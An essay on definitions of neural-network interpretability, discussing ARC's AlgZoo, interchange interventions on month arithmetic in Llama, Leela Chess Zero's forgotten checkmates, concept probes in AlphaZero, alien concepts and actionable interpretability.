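Even tiny trained networks are difficult to interpret. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes several that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest handles two numbers and has 10 parameters. The researchers examined its weights and worked out that it should make a mistake about once in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. Their estimate took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

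ARC has a stricter test for whether an explanation is complete, which measures how much luck it leaves unexplained. If a weight had an even chance of being positive or negative, checking that it is positive adds one bit of surprise. The researchers' explanation of the smallest network used 18 bits for such checks and another 22 for two pairs of numbers that had to agree to within one part in 2^11, for a total of 40. They consider the network fully understood if this total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the weights, which seems plausible here.

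This counting rules out explanations that list what the network does in every case. The number of cases grows exponentially with the network's depth, so the list for a deep network would contain far more surprise than the weights could account for. The list would be complete but would explain nothing beyond what the weights already contain.

A larger network handles ten numbers, has 432 parameters and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what several of its units do. One unit tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one. They learned enough to build their own network by hand, which has more units and is right 99% of the time. But they still don't consider the original network explained, because they can't use what they know to estimate its accuracy well.

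Under ARC's standard, these researchers earn little credit for understanding the network, although most people would say they understand a good deal about it, since they used its method to build a better one. A program that estimated the accuracy from a formal explanation would earn full credit, even if nobody had ever read the explanation. ARC calls the approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability. A summary of Hilton's talk, however, presents the matching sampling principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal workings of networks.

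The right description may depend on what someone wants to know. If a program could show that the lender's software wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, that might be all a regulator needed, but Dana still wouldn't know whether she had been wrongly refused.

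## Do definitions based on causes and mechanisms avoid the problem?

Dana could know that the lender's software wrongly refuses 2% of applicants without knowing why it refused her. The cause definition is about why the software made a decision, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the software's decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability apply this definition to neural networks. They look for the internal parts that produce a behaviour, describe what each part does, and test their account by changing the parts.

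Someone who understands the parts of a chess network may still be far too slow to work out its next move, so they couldn't play as well as it does. The argument that excludes superhuman systems therefore doesn't apply directly to definitions based on causes and mechanisms. But researchers still need predictions to check whether an explanation is correct, and some parts of a superhuman system may do things that no person can understand.

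### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Meta's language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year. On this account, when asked which month comes six months after August, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February.

Getting February right is weak evidence for the account, because the model could have found the answer in many other ways. The paper's method is to interfere with the model while it works, in what researchers call an interchange intervention. They run the model on a different question, such as which month comes three months after October, and record its activations. Then they run it on the August question again, but replace some of its activations with the recorded ones. If the account is right, the new answer depends on what those activations hold:

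| What the replaced activations hold | Sum after the swap | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| The starting month | 10 + 6 = 16 | April |
| The number of months to add | 8 + 3 = 11 | November |
| The sum | 13 | January |
| Nothing relevant | 8 + 6 = 14 | February |

April is the wrong answer to both questions. If the model says April, it is hard to explain why unless the replaced activations carried the starting month. Researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of questions and calculate a score:

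interchange intervention accuracy = pairs where the model gives the predicted answer ÷ all pairs tested

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses the same method and treats each match as one piece of evidence for the proposed account.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that a high score can still mislead, because the score is based only on final outputs and ignores the steps in between. A model that counts six places round a dial from October, without ever representing 16, would also say April. To distinguish it from a model that calculates 16 first, researchers would have to find activations that represent 16.

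Researchers also have to decide where in the model to look. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a computer searches for a combination of activations that makes the swaps produce the predicted results. The more complicated the combinations it may try, the more likely it is to find one that produces those results even when the account is false. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* warns that success is weaker evidence when the matching is flexible. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether this whole approach is enough for mechanistic interpretability.

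Prediction therefore has a smaller role in the cause definition than in Molnar's. Researchers predict what a particular change will do on a particular kind of question, and they can use a computer to work out what their account implies. A complete account would also cover the case where they change nothing, so a computer running it could predict every output. The cause definition doesn't require a person to make these predictions in their head.

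### Steps that match the network's

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation covers only the neural network, not any software around it. This is a problem for AlphaZero, which plays at a superhuman level when its network works with a search program, because even a perfect explanation of the network would leave out the search. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that explaining a model may not be enough to explain a system built around it, and say that the field settled on models largely by historical accident.

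"Ontic" means that the explanation refers to things that really exist. The false letter blaming Dana's lack of savings fails this requirement, however well it helps applicants predict the lender's decisions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi grant that simplified or fictional accounts can be useful rules of thumb, but they don't count them as mechanistic, which makes their standard stricter than Fleisher's or de Regt's.

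A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from input to output, step by step and without gaps. "AlphaZero moved its bishop to weaken Black's king" doesn't qualify, because it gives a purpose but no steps. Correlations and general laws of the kind Hempel and Oppenheim wanted don't qualify either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't expand on "falsifiable", but it normally means that some possible result would show the explanation to be wrong. For example, an answer of February would show that the explanation in the first row of the table is wrong.

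They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the model's activations at each layer, for some range of inputs. Counting round a dial and adding base-10 numbers both give the right month every time, so both are behaviourally faithful to a model that never gets a month wrong, but at most one can match the model's steps.

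By this measure, a copy of the network is a perfect explanation, because all its activations match the original's. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) makes a related point by calling the network itself the least abstract causal model of its own behavior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer that people understand something when they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce it. They add that shortness isn't sufficient, because a compressed computer file is no easier to understand than the original. They leave what makes one explanation better than another to future work.

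How much an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to nudge a model's behaviour, but guaranteeing its safety requires a precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that people can interpret a network only to a chosen degree of precision, not in general. So even with a definition based on mechanisms, we still have to say who wants the explanation and what for, which was also the trouble with Dana's letter.

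### A checkmate found and then forgotten

People who have correctly identified a mechanism can't always predict what the network will do, even when the mechanism is working. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of such cases.

Sandmann and colleagues studied the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, like AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had shown that when this network selects a move, it uses information about the moves that would follow. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move the network would output if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network produced a different one. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles end in checkmate.

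The network was still using its look-ahead when it chose a move other than the correct one. To check this, the researchers set to zero a single number that controls how much information passes from the square where the player's second move would land back to the square where the first would land. In one puzzle, this cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 62% of the forgotten puzzles, zeroing that number had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 numbers in the same part of the network together.

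Most of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the network's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that this preference was overriding the look-ahead. They adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that the opponent's threats would affect its choice of move less, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had got wrong before and failed 129 that it had got right. Adjustments in random directions helped much less.

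Someone who knew only about the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted checkmate in many of these positions. Their account of the look-ahead would have been true but incomplete, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the whole chain from input to output. It is hard to know when researchers have found the whole chain. Sandmann and colleagues' account is also incomplete, since they say they can't describe exactly how the network implements its caution.

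Even with that gap, they could predict that making the network less cautious would lead it to solve more of these puzzles, without having to predict its move in any particular position. People can make this kind of prediction about a system that plays much better than they do.

### Human ideas in a network that never saw a human game

Chess players already have the idea of caution. If everything inside a superhuman system matched an idea people already have, people could in principle understand its parts. AlphaZero is a good system to check for such ideas, because it learned without human games and so couldn't have picked them up by imitation.

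McGrath and colleagues tested whether they could read human concepts from the activations of AlphaZero's network. For each concept, they fitted a probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote formulas for things like king safety.

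The most surprising success was predicting Stockfish's overall score for a position, which combines all of its formulas. McGrath and colleagues rated predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. Halfway through the network's 20 layers, the probe scored over 0.75. Many concepts were easier to read from the activations than from the raw board, which suggests that the network had partly computed them. Probes for a few concepts, mostly about pawns, did badly at every layer.

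McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe disagreed most with Stockfish. In all 12 of those where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to allow for this because its search follows exchanges to the end, but AlphaZero's network does because its search may stop halfway through one.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect whether a position showed one of six concepts, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a knight that pawns protect deep in enemy territory). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically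 50–65%, and guessing would score about 50%.

They also tried Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Their best probe's accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% on Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network's deeper layers develop "alien representations" and that its grasp of human concepts depends on memorised patterns.

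The decline is real, but the evidence doesn't justify the word "alien". McGrath and colleagues found a similar drop in AlphaZero for threats and for the balance of pieces, and offered two ordinary explanations. The network may have used the information and then discarded it, or it may still hold it in a form that a simple probe can't read. In the August example, the model no longer needs the number 14 once it has February, so a search for 14 in its last layer might find nothing, even though the model had reasoned exactly as a person would.

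Leela is also evidence against the idea that later layers must be strange. Its late layers choose much stronger moves than its early ones, and the moves differ partly in favouring safety, a preference any chess player would recognise. However, Sandmann and colleagues measured this from the moves each layer preferred, so a probe might have given a different result.

Even a successful probe tests only the first of three conditions that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt for saying that activations represent something, such as a threat to the queen. The activations must carry information about the threat. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network play worse. And it must be possible to change the activations so that the network mistakes a safe queen for a threatened one. The probe might even be detecting something that usually accompanies the threat, as McGrath and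 colleagues acknowledge.

The other conditions are hard to test in chess because changing one concept on the board can change another. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety exposes the king. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, as Sandmann and colleagues did, but this may put the network into a state it would never reach on its own and produce nonsense.

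Even better probes couldn't find a concept that no person has, because a probe needs a concept that people have already defined. McGrath and colleagues also tried methods that don't start from human concepts, such as splitting the activations into simpler components, but they call those findings preliminary. The search that produced the grandmasters' puzzles was also meant to find unfamiliar concepts, but it discarded any that a weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, so it would have missed the hardest ones.

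### Concepts that no person could learn

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a machine relies on it but nobody can effectively translate it into terms people understand. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, an assumption they name the principle of explanatory optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most important behaviour under the same conditions.

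They offer no argument that either form is true, and invite others to prove or refute them. That would be difficult at present, because they haven't defined the class of intelligences. If someone found an incomprehensible system, a defender could say it belonged to a different class.

They would model a proof of explanatory optimism on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. People can also simulate a computer by following a program's instructions on paper. But someone who spent 55 years calculating GPT-1's next word by hand would have simulated the model without learning anything about why it produced that word. The proof would have to show that a short enough explanation exists, which is a much stronger claim than that people can simulate the model.

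The weak form has a further problem when a system outperforms people. Even if they understand most of its behaviour, the rest may be what makes it better than they are. Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, believes this happens in particle physics. Physicists identify top quarks from the debris of their decay. Traditionally they look for particular signs, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson, but neural networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Researchers can extract from a network a few simple measurements that account for part of its success. Schwartz says the network always does better than those measurements alone, and that this margin is the key to its power.

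He expects the margin to keep growing, and says explaining a machine's concepts to people is like teaching calculus to a cat. He doesn't think this matters much. People admire athletes and artists who do things they can't, and he looks forward to reading AI research that goes beyond what he can understand.

Part of his case compares the number of parameters in language models, which was growing about tenfold a year, with the number of connections in animal brains. Size is a poor guide to whether people can understand a system. The perfect chess program would need more calculation than any computer could ever do, yet its method can be described in a paragraph. The physics example is stronger, though it shows only that nobody had explained the margin when he wrote.

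Anna Golubeva replied in *On interpretability in AI* (2022) that people already use AI in medicine, so it needs to be explained. She describes a model for classifying X-rays that worked on images from one laboratory but did badly on images from another. Researchers removed parts of the images and found that the model was relying largely on the markers that laboratories put in the margins. After they corrected this, its accuracy still varied with image size, the scanner, and the patient's age and ethnicity.

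Schwartz asks why anyone should expect machines to be able to explain things to people. Golubeva answers, "Because we build these machines". That seems hasty, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that engineers set up the training but don't design what the network learns, so building a network doesn't mean knowing how it works. Schwartz was also closer to the truth about capabilities. Golubeva thought language models were far from writing a coherent scientific paper, but they have since solved major open problems in mathematics.

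But her X-ray example still holds, because the researchers found the fault without understanding how the model recognised disease or knowing whether it used any concept that radiologists lack. People may therefore be able to understand why a system fails, even if Schwartz is right that they will never understand what makes it superhuman.

Quintin Pope's online essay *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* bases its optimism on what researchers have learned about brains with simple tools. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered regions of rats' brains where an electric current acts as a reward and changes what the rats do, and in 1963 Robert Heath reported similar results in people. Pope compares this work to studying a collection of alien AI systems with 1960s technology and no more than ten electrodes for each, from which most people would expect to learn very little.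 Because brains did not evolve to be easy to study, Pope infers that engineers who try to make powerful systems easy to study should be able to build ones that are easier to study than brains.

Pope counts a system as interpretable if people can understand its algorithms in the abstract, or can change its internal states with useful and predictable effects. The rat experiments are good evidence for the second ability but little evidence for the first, since Olds and Milner could change an animal's behaviour without knowing how its brain worked. The comparison with imaginary aliens doesn't cover superhuman systems, because the aliens are no smarter than people.

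A reader raised the harder case in the comments, arguing that researchers will always find some clues about what a network is doing but may never be able to understand it from top to bottom. The reader gave the example of the string theorist Ed Witten, whose concepts they said they would never grasp beyond a vague idea of what each was related to. Pope replied that clues and full understanding are two ends of one scale. He also speculated that people might one day learn a network's concepts by receiving its activations directly in their brains.

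Witten's concepts aren't alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, because string theorists teach them to students. They are an example of concepts that some people understand and others don't. Nobody has shown that any existing network contains a concept that no person could understand, and it isn't clear what evidence would show it. When researchers fail to explain part of a network, that part may use an alien concept, or the researchers may not have found the right explanation yet.

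### What an explanation lets people do

Researchers could put this dispute aside and ask whether their explanations are useful. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should judge its work this way. They call work actionable if it leads people to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, for some purpose outside interpretability research. The decision might be to remove bad training data, overrule a diagnosis or refuse a licence.

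Orgad and colleagues think the field has often avoided this test. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who described the work as insufficiently actionable. Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. Orgad and colleagues want them to compare with simpler options as well, such as rewording a model's instructions or training it further. On one benchmark, those two options often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

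Orgad and colleagues still include a requirement about causes. If researchers say they have found the part of a language model that compares items when it sorts a list, they should be able to change that part so that two chosen items swap places, without affecting the model's other abilities. Orgad and colleagues separately require that an explanation be understandable, because an accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who needs it.

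A superhuman system can easily meet this standard. A hospital that discovers its X-ray model relies on laboratory markers can stop using it on another laboratory's images, even if it outperforms radiologists on other images. Orgad and colleagues also cite the grandmaster experiment as an example of a concrete and well-tested action, but that description is generous because the experiment had no control group.

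Some researchers reject the standard or want a narrower one. David Bau defends research driven by curiosity, because nobody knows in advance which findings will be useful. Others think safety is the only use that should count. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every project to be useful immediately, and that helping people build better models counts too.

A forum post on *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more basic objection to a similar emphasis on practical results: "usefulness is not the same as understanding." It discusses tools that answer questions about a model's activations in plain English. Such a tool might report that the model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activations supports this. A safety team could find the tool helpful for months before a false report misled them.

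Sandmann and colleagues' adjustment to Leela shows that an explanation can meet one standard without meeting another. The adjustment rests on a real but incomplete account of why the network discards winning moves, so it provides some understanding of the cause. It also makes the network better at puzzles. But Leela recovers many of the same moves if it searches for longer, so a chess player who only wanted better moves might have no use for the explanation.
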